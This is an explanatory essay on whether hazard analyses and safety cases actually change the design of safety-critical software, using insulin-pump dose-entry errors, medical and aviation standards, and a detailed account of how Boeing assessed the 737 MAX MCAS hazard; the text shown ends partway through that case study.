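# When Safety Paperwork Fails to Change the Design: Evidence from Safety-Critical Software and Its Meaning for Frontier AI

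## What safety documents must engineers write, and how are they meant to change a design?

Safety-critical software, such as the software that runs insulin pumps, flight controls, train doors and car brakes, can injure or kill people when it fails. Companies that make these products must search the design for ways it could cause harm, decide what to do about each one, and keep a written record of both. Regulators rely on that record because they cannot watch the engineers at work. This work makes a product safer only if it leads someone to change the product or find good reasons to leave it alone. Engineers have long complained that companies can produce the record without doing either. Developers of the most capable AI systems now publish similar safety documents, and the same doubt applies to them.

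### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as an insulin pump delivering too much insulin. The harm, if nobody steps in, is severe hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood sugar that can kill. Engineers distinguish the hazard from the harm because they can act on the hazard and its causes, but not on what happens inside the patient.

A hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards, their causes and their consequences. Its useful output is a set of requirements, which state what the design must do or must never do. The team keeps a risk file that records each hazard, a rating of its risk, the measure against it and the test of that measure. The running list of hazards in the file is called the hazard log. A risk control is any measure that removes a hazard or reduces its risk. It can be a redesigned circuit or just a sentence in the manual, so a team can fill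 the file with risk controls without changing the product.

Traceability means recorded links from each hazard to the requirement, code and test that address it. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own software projects, requires links that work in both directions. Engineers can follow them forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. When a requirement changes, the links show which parts of the design, code and tests the change affects.

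A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases spread through European industry after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that operators had previously claimed safety mostly by meeting the regulator's prescriptive codes, but now had to make the argument themselves. He warns that a company can have a document called a safety case that doesn't make this argument. He found that safety cases often contained hundreds of pages of analysis but little explanation of how the evidence supported the claim.

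Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds a small safety case for an insulin pump. Its top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and the safety case makes a supporting claim about each. (Hawkins counts low blood sugar itself as a hazard, but usage varies between fields.) In his example, the developers then look for flaws in their own argument. They recall that some patients have had allergic reactions to pump materials, and they add this missing hazard to the log. Hawkins wants safety cases to shape the system in this way because many, in practice, only describe it.

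### Four ways to search for hazards

Functional hazard assessment starts from what a product does, before anyone has decided how it will do it. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, describes the aviation version, in which experts fill in a table with each function, the phases of operation in which it matters, the ways it can fail, the effects and the possible mitigations. For a pump, one function is "deliver the dose the user asked for", and one failure is delivering more. The more severe the failure, the more rigorously the team must check the design later. Mbaye and colleagues note that if the assessment leads to the wrong requirements, the system can be unsafe however rigorously the team tests it.

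Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. In the pump, for example, the box where the user types a dose could ignore a decimal point. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and ranks the failures by the product of the three scores, called the risk priority number.

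Fault tree analysis runs the other way. The analyst begins with one bad outcome, say "pump delivers ten times the intended dose", and asks which events could combine to produce it, joining them with AND and OR down to events that need no further explanation. A simple tree for the pump has a wrong number on the screen (because the software drops the decimal point OR the user types an extra zero) AND a user who confirms it without noticing. The smallest combinations that suffice for the outcome are the minimal cut sets. This tree has two:

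- the software drops the point, and the user misses it;
- the user types an extra zero, and misses it.

The tree also shows the effect of a design change. If the pump refuses every dose above a fixed limit, an overdose above that limit also requires the limit check to fail, so both cut sets grow from two events to three. User training doesn't change the tree's structure and at best makes one of its events less likely.

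Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst draws the system's control loops, lists the commands that would be unsafe, and works out how each could happen. The method can find accidents in which nothing breaks, such as when a user types ".2", the app reads it as 2, and the pump delivers 2, with every part working as programmed.

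Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA yielded more distinct software safety requirements than the two older methods but took longer. Because the participants were students, the results are only a rough guide to how professionals would perform. The experiment also counted written requirements and did not measure whether they changed a design.

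### What the main rules demand

The central medical standard is ISO 14971, which covers a device from first conception to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) confirmed the third edition as current after a 2025 review. The manufacturer must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, though the standard does not specify the level. It must also keep a risk management file that traces every hazard through its rating, its control, the test of that control and the remaining risk. The analysis must include foreseeable misuse. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, quotes the standard's definition of this as unintended use that "can result from readily predictable human behavior". Leaving out the zero before a decimal point fits this definition well.

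IEC 62304 governs the medical software itself. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause, and requires more evidence for the classes with greater potential harm. One chapter requires the manufacturer to identify how the software could contribute to a hazardous situation, define risk controls, verify them, and reassess the risks when the software changes. The current version is the 2006 edition, amended in 2015. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected the second edition no earlier than 2028, and possibly in 2029. The institute also reported that even some large corporations write their software requirements twice, once for the auditors and once for the developers.

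In the United States, the legal duty changed on February 2, 2026, when the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect. The rule, issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, adopts ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, including its specific requirement for risk management. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, that the old rule explicitly addressed risk management in a subsection on design, while the new one addresses it throughout. FDA also changed its inspections that day, and they now examine the design much more directly than a check that the paperwork exists would. According to *FDA QMSR*, a guide by the consultancy NAMSA, inspectors examine whether design changes match the risks a company has identified and whether the company reassessed its risks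 after each change.

Aircraft makers work mainly with two documents, both formally optional. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems, including functional hazard assessment, fault trees and FMEA. The current edition, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), allows that other processes may work equally well. DO-178C, published in 2011, covers the software. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance, but a company that takes this route must follow the FAA's guidance in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets out much the same terms for Europe. The safety assessment determines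 how severe a function's failure would be, and that severity sets the software's level. The level determines which objectives the software team must meet and what evidence it must keep, including a plan for certification at the start and a summary of what the team accomplished at the end.

Cars, trains and hospital software have their own versions:

- ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, asks carmakers for a hazard analysis during the concept phase. Each hazardous event gets an integrity level from A to D, according to the severity of the harm, how often drivers meet the situation and how well they could control it. The maker also writes a safety case.
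- For railways in Europe, EN 50126 sets out the safety life cycle and its hazard log, EN 50128 covers software (EN 50716 replaced it in 2023), and EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling systems.
- In the English National Health Service, DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other bodies that put it to use. Both call for a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a named clinician who takes responsibility for them.

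### The intended loop

These rules follow roughly the same cycle. The team finds a hazard and rates it by how severe and how likely the harm would be. It compares the rating with the criterion it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the team chooses a control, and a control inside the product adds a requirement and changes the design. The team then tests whether the control is in place and works. It must also check whether the control has created a new hazard, since a dose limit could prevent a patient from getting a large dose they need. Then it rates the risk again.

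Every later change to the product starts the cycle over, because a change can undo old controls or introduce new faults. Engineers check for this with a change impact analysis. In the FAA's version, the developer must determine the extent of the change, its effects, and the verification needed to show that the software still works as intended.

Whether these documents change a design depends on when engineers write them. A British defence standard that Kelly quotes tells engineers to begin the safety case early, so that they can deal with hazards "while the opportunities for their exclusion exist". Another asks for three versions: a preliminary one after the review of the system requirements, an interim one after the first system design, and a final one just before the system enters service. Kelly also retells the story of a treatment plant at the Sellafield nuclear site. Its designers settled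 on a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that nobody could write a convincing safety case. A second proposal, developed the same way, also failed. The designers reached an acceptable design only with the third redesign, when they included the needs of the safety case in the design requirements from the beginning. The analysis did change this plant, but at great expense. Engineers with less money or a closer deadline would be tempted to keep the design and adjust the argument instead.

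### Why removing a hazard ranks above warning about it

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls by preference. The manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe. If that is not practicable, it should add protective measures, such as an automatic cut-off or an alarm. Information and training for users come last, because a warning works only if the user reads, understands and remembers it and acts on it at the right moment, whereas a control inside the product works for every user at all times. FDA's list of infusion pump problems includes warnings that appear so often that users come to ignore them, and a message that does not make clear whether pressing "confirm" accepts the warning or the infusion settings.

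A 2023 recall shows that telling users to check for an error may not prevent injuries. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes a fault in a phone app that controls an insulin pump. If a user changed a dose to less than one unit and typed the decimal point first, the app ignored the point. An entry of ".2" became 2 units, and ".20" could become 20. The app showed the wrong number on two screens before delivering any insulin, and the user guide already told people to check the amount, as Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) noted. Two users still reported injuries. On November 30, Insulet wrote to customers asking them to type a zero first and check the dose at each step. It released corrected software on December 7, and from December 20 the app would not run without the update. FDA put the recall, which covered 28,919 devices in the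 United States, in its most serious class.

The fault was in the phone app but not in Insulet's own handheld controllers in the United States, which ran a lower-numbered version of the software. Moving to phones was therefore the kind of change after which engineers must start the safety work again.

Tandem, another pump maker, had both kinds of control on the market at once. In February 2022, it warned European users of one model that they could enter and confirm a background insulin rate with a misplaced decimal point (Whooley, 2022, *Tandem Diabetes warns on some t:slim X2 insulin pumps*). It asked them to take extra care and promised a software update. A sister model already had a built-in feature called "Basal Limit".

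### One hazard, two rows

Suppose a company is designing an insulin pump that takes its doses from a phone. The team has sketched the entry screen but hasn't settled the code. During the hazard analysis, somebody asks what happens if the dose is wrong by a factor of ten, for example if a patient wants 2.5 units but the decimal point is lost and the pump receives 25. The clinicians on the team judge that this could kill the patient. The review *Ambulatory chemotherapy* notes that infusion pumps have registered 10 mL an hour as 100, and Masci's *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software* identifies common design errors in such software so that others can turn them into safety requirements. Because the error is plausible and could be fatal, the risk fails the company's criterion.

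So the team writes two requirements. The entry box must read every decimal point correctly or reject the entry. The pump must reject any single dose above a maximum that a clinician sets for the patient, here 10 units, whatever the phone sends. The second requirement shapes the architecture because the check has to be in the pump, where a fault in the app cannot affect it. At this stage, adding the check takes a few days' work. Programmers build it, and testers confirm that the pump rejects a command for 25 units. Programmable pumps in clinical use routinely have software limits on dose and rate, according to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*.

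The limit does not catch every tenfold overdose. A child who needs 0.2 units and gets 2 has received ten times the right dose, but 2 is well under the ceiling. Only the requirement on the entry box addresses this error, and the team learns that it needs both controls only by working through small doses as well as large ones.

Now suppose the company leaves the analysis until the software is finished and the application to the regulator is nearly due. Building a limit into the pump would mean new code, another round of tests and a missed deadline, so the analyst writes "user training" under risk control in the same row of the table. This is after-the-fact documentation, which means a safety document written once the decisions it describes are hard to change.

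| When the team fills in the row | Hazard | Cause | Risk control | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code is settled | Pump delivers ten times the intended dose | Decimal point lost at entry | Entry box rejects unreadable numbers; pump refuses doses above 10 units | Test report: pump refused 25 units | Acceptable |
| After the software is finished | Pump delivers ten times the intended dose | Decimal point lost at entry | User training | Training slides; attendance list | Acceptable |

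Both rows complete the form, with a hazard, a cause, a control, some evidence and a risk judged acceptable. In the second row, the risk is judged acceptable because the analyst assumes that trained users will notice a wrong number. That row may still comply with the standard, which permits training as a control where nothing better is practicable, and by that date nothing better looks practicable. But only the first row led to a change in the product. If a patient using the second pump asks for 2.5 units and the screen shows 25, the pump will deliver 25 unless the patient notices the error.

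## How can anyone tell whether a document changed a design?

Someone who read only the insulin pump's finished risk file could not tell whether the analysis had affected the pump. To find out, they would have to ask the counterfactual question of whether the product would have been different without the analysis. The answer is probably yes for the pump with the dose limit, because the team added the limit after finding the hazard, and no for the pump with the training slides.

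Nobody can check this directly, because a company normally develops a product only once. In *Safety Cases*, a paper on whether the method works, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that safety assurance is already expensive, so managers are unlikely to pay for it twice just to allow a comparison. A good team might also have added the dose limit without any formal analysis. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe a 2014 workshop on software safety standards where several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. In such a team, careful engineers produce both a good file and a safe pump, and the file may have contributed little to the pump's safety.

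The duty to do a safety analysis can also affect a design before anyone writes the document. Graydon and Holloway suggest that developers may follow better practices because they know an assessor could refuse to certify the product. The design would then have improved even if the document itself changed nothing.

A useful analysis does not always lead to a change, because the design may already be sound. In that case, the better question is whether the analysis would have led to a change if the design had been dangerous.

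### Five outcomes

For any one hazard, such as the tenfold overdose, there are five possible outcomes:

1. The document is missing. Nobody analysed the hazard, or nobody kept the analysis.
2. The document was late. The analyst wrote it after the team had settled the design, as with the training slides.
3. The document was in time but ignored. The analyst asked for a dose limit while the code was still open, and the company released the pump without one.
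4. The document was in time but wrong or out of date. The analyst judged that the app could never lose a decimal point, or the analysis was right for an earlier version of the product.
5. The document changed the design. The team added the limit because of the analysis.

One product can show several of these outcomes, because its risk file covers many hazards. Distinguishing the outcomes helps because they need different remedies. An earlier deadline may prevent late documents, but it won't stop a manager from ignoring one that arrives on time.

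Safety cases can come late too. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a safety case as a diagram, to document decisions they have already made. Hawkins adds that a late start increases the pressure to show that the system is safe, so people look for evidence that supports this conclusion and tend to overlook other evidence. Some critics say that safety cases appear only at the end of development, but Habli and colleagues reject this claim.

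An analysis can be on time and still set the wrong requirement. Suppose the pump's hazard analysis had set the maximum dose at 100 units instead of 10. The programmers could build that limit correctly and the testers could confirm that it works, but the pump could still give a patient an overdose of 25 units.

Documents also go out of date when the product changes. A change impact analysis should catch this, but the analysis is often difficult. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), an interview study at a maker of industrial control systems, attributes the difficulty to the size and complexity of the systems.

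### The signs, and how they mislead

Investigators have to infer the outcome from what a project leaves behind.

| Sign | Outcome it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis in the company's records | Missing | A supplier may hold it, or engineers may have dealt with the hazard without writing anything down |
| First version dated after the team settled the design | Late | The file may replace earlier notes; an early date may come from a template copied from an older product |
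| Hazard still open, or a recommendation refused, at release | Ignored | Managers may have had good reasons, or nobody updated the log |
| Analysis covers an older version, or rules out a failure that later happens | Wrong or out of date | The update may not affect the hazard; a rare failure can follow a reasonable estimate |
| Change request that cites a hazard | Changed the design | Someone may have cited the hazard to win approval for a change they wanted anyway |
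| Feature dropped after the analysis | Changed the design | The feature may have cost too much or taken too long |
| Release delayed after the analysis | Changed the design | The team may have spent the delay finishing documents |

Dates are the easiest sign to check, and the useful comparison is between when the hazard first appeared in the document and when the team settled the relevant part of the design. The date on the final version isn't enough, since even a safety case begun early gets its last version just before the system enters service.

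A change request is better evidence when it comes with the design from before and after the change. Investigators also need the dates of the links between hazards and requirements, because an engineer can add those links just before an audit.

Most of these signs are also easier to find when the correction required a lot of rework. The designers of the Sellafield plant that Kelly describes left a clear record because they had to start again twice. A team that adds a dose limit to a sketch delays no release, drops no feature, and may not file a change request. Hazard analysis can therefore leave the least evidence when it is most effective and requires the least rework.

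People outside the company see much less. FDA's recall notice for the Omnipod 5 app describes the fault and the injuries but doesn't include Insulet's risk file. A reader can't tell from the notice whether the engineers overlooked the lost decimal point, judged the risk acceptable or failed to repeat an earlier analysis for phones.

### When passing a review means little

A regulator who must approve the pump also wants to know how much a favourable review should raise confidence in it. This is the review's probative value, and it depends on whether the result would have been different had the pump been unsafe. A reviewer who checks only that every row of the risk file is complete, for example, would approve both the pump with the dose limit and the pump with the training slides. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness"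 for cases where safety activities provide assurance that nobody has good reason to accept, and they find it in both past accidents and everyday safety work.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of designs have a serious flaw, and a lenient review passes 99% of the sound designs and 95% of the flawed ones. A stricter review also passes 99% of the sound designs but only 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 900 are sound and 100 are flawed, which gives these results:

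| | Lenient review | Stricter review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound designs that pass | 891 | 891 |
| Flawed designs that pass | 95 | 30 |
| All designs that pass | 986 | 921 |
| Chance that a passed design is flawed | 95 ÷ 986 = 9.6% | 30 ÷ 921 = 3.3% |

Before any review, the chance of a serious flaw was 10%. Passing the lenient review lowers it only to 9.6%, so the regulator learns almost nothing. Passing the stricter review cuts the chance by about two thirds.

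In general, let *p* be the share of designs with a flaw, *f* the share of flawed designs that pass and *s* the share of sound designs that pass. The chance that a passed design has a flaw is *pf* ÷ (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*). For a given *p*, this chance depends only on the ratio of *f* to *s*. If the ratio is 1, flawed designs pass at the same rate as sound ones, so a pass doesn't change the chance that a design has a flaw. The ratio is 0.96 for the lenient review and 0.30 for the stricter one.

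More reviews of the same kind don't help much. A design that passes ten lenient reviews still has a 6.9% chance of a serious flaw, about twice the chance after a single strict review. Even that figure assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all ten accept the same wrong assumption about how patients type numbers, the last nine reviews add very little.

The share of designs that pass doesn't measure how good a review is, either. The lenient review passes 98.6% of all designs, and the stricter review would pass 98.7% if only 0.5% of the designs were flawed. To tell these situations apart, someone has to find out how often the review passes a flawed design. One way is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. Graydon and Holloway describe this kind of experiment for inspections of software code.

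### Improving a design and proving it safe

An analysis can make a product much safer and still be poor evidence of safety. In *Safety Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae (2014) argues that much of the work that goes into a safe design shows only that the engineers tried hard. An early meeting about dose entry may give the team the idea for the dose limit, but its minutes don't show that the limit works. The regulator needs the record of the test in which the pump refused 25 units.

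A test can also provide good evidence without changing the design. Suppose testers send a finished pump 100,000 varied commands, and it handles every one correctly. The test is good evidence about those commands, but the pump is unchanged. Rae makes this point about numerical risk analysis, which he says improves safety directly only if it reveals problems that people then fix, and is otherwise "evidence without improvement".

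The stricter review in the example could have either result. If the company corrects all 70 flawed designs that the review stops, the number of flawed products falls from 100 to 30. If managers release every design anyway, all 100 flawed products reach the market. The review is equally accurate in both cases, and about 89% of the designs it stops are flawed. The difference is that the company ignores the review in the second case.

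Rae asked the other engineers on the list how often they had seen a safety analysis of a nearly complete design reveal a danger and lead to a correction. He had seen many numerical analyses of such designs himself, but they had led to corrections only when somebody reviewed them, never while the analysts were carrying them out. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that an independent reader may find problems that the analysts missed.

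### What researchers know about safety cases

Regulators and companies in many industries rely on safety cases. Habli and two colleagues looked for research showing that money spent on a safety case improves safety more than the same money spent on other safety work. They found very little and concluded that the evidence is weak. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success.

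The main study Habli and colleagues found was *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a report published by NASA. (An assurance case is a safety case extended to other properties, such as security.) According to Habli and colleagues, the report relies entirely on earlier publications and on interviews in which people described their own work. It is therefore better evidence of what practitioners believe than of what safety cases do. Its seven claims include that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, that they allocate responsibility better and that they offer an efficient path to certification. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to test.

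Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, broke the claims down into narrower claims that a certain form of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative would. Habli and colleagues find these easier to test but object that they leave out the type of system and the circumstances in which engineers build it. They also describe success stories from large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

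Habli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory. A variance theory is about whether one thing varies with another, such as whether companies that write safety cases have fewer accidents. A process theory describes how the effect happens. For the pump, an engineer writing the argument might notice that nothing stops a tenfold dose and tell the designer, who then adds a limit. Researchers can look for each of these steps inside one company, without waiting years for enough accidents to accumulate. Habli and colleagues want both kinds of theory, but they think the field badly needs process theories because large experiments are hard to run.

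As an example of what such research might find, they imagine a study in which the people writing a safety case discover contradictions in it. The discovery changes the designers' view of the system's safety, but the size of the change depends on whether the designers see the writers as competent and important. If real studies found this, it would help explain why companies ignore some documents that are correct and on time.

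Habli and colleagues also sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the usual DO-178C records. Researchers would first check whether engineers had become better at understanding and controlling the software's contribution to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years. They suggest that a clearer and more rigorous argument could plausibly make little difference for ordinary wheel brakes on a piloted aircraft but reduce safety events when an unmanned aircraft taxis by itself. They have not run the study, and they are unsure whether industry would pay for one like it.

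Safety cases may still be useful even though the evidence for them is weak. Habli and colleagues note that few safety practices have better support, because the effects of such practices are hard to measure. They also think it very unlikely that a safety case has no effect, if only because it costs money that the company could have spent on other safety work. A safety case that doesn't change the design may therefore leave a product less safe than if the company had spent the money on more tests.

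Standards in general have the same problem. Graydon and Holloway note that aviation's excellent safety record doesn't prove that its software standards are the reason for it. Serious accidents are too rare for reliable statistics, and companies are reluctant to share their records. Those records may also not be comparable, because one company may log every defect while another logs only those that remain after its programmers have tested each piece of code.

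### Why accidents give a distorted picture

Much of the detailed public evidence about safety documents comes from accidents. After a crash or a death, investigators can demand internal records that companies normally keep private, as they did after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their reports can show how an analysis went wrong but not how often this happens, because products whose analysis worked are less likely to have accidents.

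Another invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 200 products each start with a dangerous flaw. The hazard analysis leads the team to correct the flaw in 150 of them but not in the other 50. Over the following years, 2% of the corrected products (3) and 20% of the uncorrected ones (10) have a serious accident. Someone who reads all 13 accident reports will find that the analysis failed in 77% of them, although it failed for only 25% of the products. Studies with a comparison group avoid this problem if they also include products that had no accident.

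*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) calls accidents "the most interesting and least useful" things for safety researchers to study. Researchers almost always depend on information that investigators have already selected and interpreted. Each accident is also so complex that people can explain it in several ways. An accident report alone can't show what was unusual about the project. If investigators find an unsigned hazard log, they may blame it for the accident, but the company's safe products may have unsigned logs too.

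Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether a better document would have changed a design. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, as Hawkins recounts. The inquiry had studied the existing safety case in detail, but its members already knew which hazard had mattered, while the engineers who wrote it had to find that hazard among many others.

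Prevented accidents leave much less evidence than accidents that happen. If a dose limit stops an overdose, the patient may see an error message and type the number again. If the team removes the hazard while the pump is still a sketch, there isn't even an error message. Nobody opens an investigation, and the engineers may soon forget that the first sketch was dangerous. Rae and colleagues note that people easily overlook safety because it consists of things that don't happen. They want researchers to watch engineers at work instead of relying on accident reports and surveys. A researcher who was there could see the team change the sketch and ask why.

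## What happened to the hazard assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX flight software?

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and flight software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Almost six years before the first crash, Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Investigators later obtained Boeing engineers' emails, meeting notes and safety files, which show much of how Boeing did the analysis.

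### What MCAS did

Boeing launched the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote from some 600,000 pages of records, the company believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737 instead. The 737 sits low, so the engines had to sit further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The rules require a smooth response when pilots pull back the control column, but in a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the column slacken.

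Boeing turned to software after finding that small metal vanes on the wings didn't solve the problem. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight, alternating between them. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS started again. To keep it from restarting, the pilots had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with a separate pair of switches.

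### How Boeing rated the hazard

Aircraft makers rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how reliable the equipment must be. FAA guidance rules out designs in which the failure of a single part can cause a catastrophe. A lower rating can therefore allow the maker to use one sensor instead of two.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reports in its 2019 recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, that Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Boeing rated it "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, in more extreme conditions that airliners seldom enter.

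The "hazardous" rating set a target probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in those extreme conditions only a thousandth of the time. The system could then fail with a probability of one in ten thousand, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities questioned this step, arguing that the one-in-a-thousand figure was for choosing which test flights to make. Using it here allowed the system to be a thousand times less reliable.

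Most of the dates below come from the records that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1, 2012 | A Boeing engineer reports on simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser. One pilot reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". |
| June 7, 2013 | Meeting notes warn that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". |
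| July 8, 2015 | Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS record the ten-second result. MCAS can move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. |
| December 17, 2015 | An engineer asks whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS. |
| March 30, 2016 | Managers approve a version that also works at low speed and can move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Hours later, Boeing asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agrees. |
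| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers discuss faulty sensors and repeated activation, and decide against a redesign. |
| November–December 2016 | Boeing submits the stabiliser's safety assessment. The FAA accepts it and delegates the approval to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. |
| March 8, 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft. |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds it, three days after the second crash. |

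### Pilots who had four seconds

Both ratings depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would readily notice the stabiliser moving, counter it at once and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It used the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. In the accidents, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' displays show conflicting speeds and altitudes. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the crews had to work out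 which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these numbers. Test pilots know which fault is coming. FAA studies of private pilots had found that some took many seconds, or minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Boeing reasoned that a pilot could easily correct the stabiliser's movement because MCAS moved it by 0.27 degrees a second, or only a little over one degree in four seconds.

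The 2016 redesign made the pilot's reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would reach its original limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stop before the pilot was expected to react. It would take more than nine seconds to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews who faced the fault in flight responded as Boeing had assumed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. After several MCAS activations, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The crew on the accident flight countered MCAS more than 20 times without cutting the power. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power while the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power, and MCAS activated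 once more.

Of the five outcomes, this part of the analysis fits "in time but wrong". Boeing began it more than four years before certification, when changes were still possible. The engineer who reported the 2012 tests asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating to catastrophic, because some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing left the assessment unchanged and repeated the ten-second result in six editions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018.

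The 2012 simulator result was a good reason to test more pilots, with all the alarms sounding. Boeing could fairly answer that one slow pilot is weak evidence and that four seconds was typical. But a typical reaction time isn't enough to rate a hazard that can kill everyone on board, because the accident will happen to the crew that reacts slowly.

### One sensor

Boeing engineers asked about the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor at least twice. In December 2015 one of them, who was also authorised to do certification work for the FAA, wrote, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight. A week later, a meeting concluded that other systems would react to such a failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison,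 and that no redesign was needed.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column. The sensors were also known to be vulnerable. They stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

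Boeing's formal analysis missed the problem because it covered only the worst case. Boeing studied how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it examined only one combination, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that because Boeing already rated this combination as catastrophic, it did not examine lesser failures or update the study when it added MCAS. One of those lesser failures, a false reading from one sensor while the other still works, is much more likely than two failures together and occurred on both accident flights.

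The formal analysis of this hazard was missing, and the engineers who raised it informally were overruled or wrongly reassured. The mistake about pilots made it easier to leave the analysis out. Boeing's "major" rating did not require a second sensor, so nobody had to justify having only one.

### A redesign that outran the analysis

Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016 because test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The new limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer was more than four times the old one. A change impact analysis should have led the engineers to revisit the hazard assessment.

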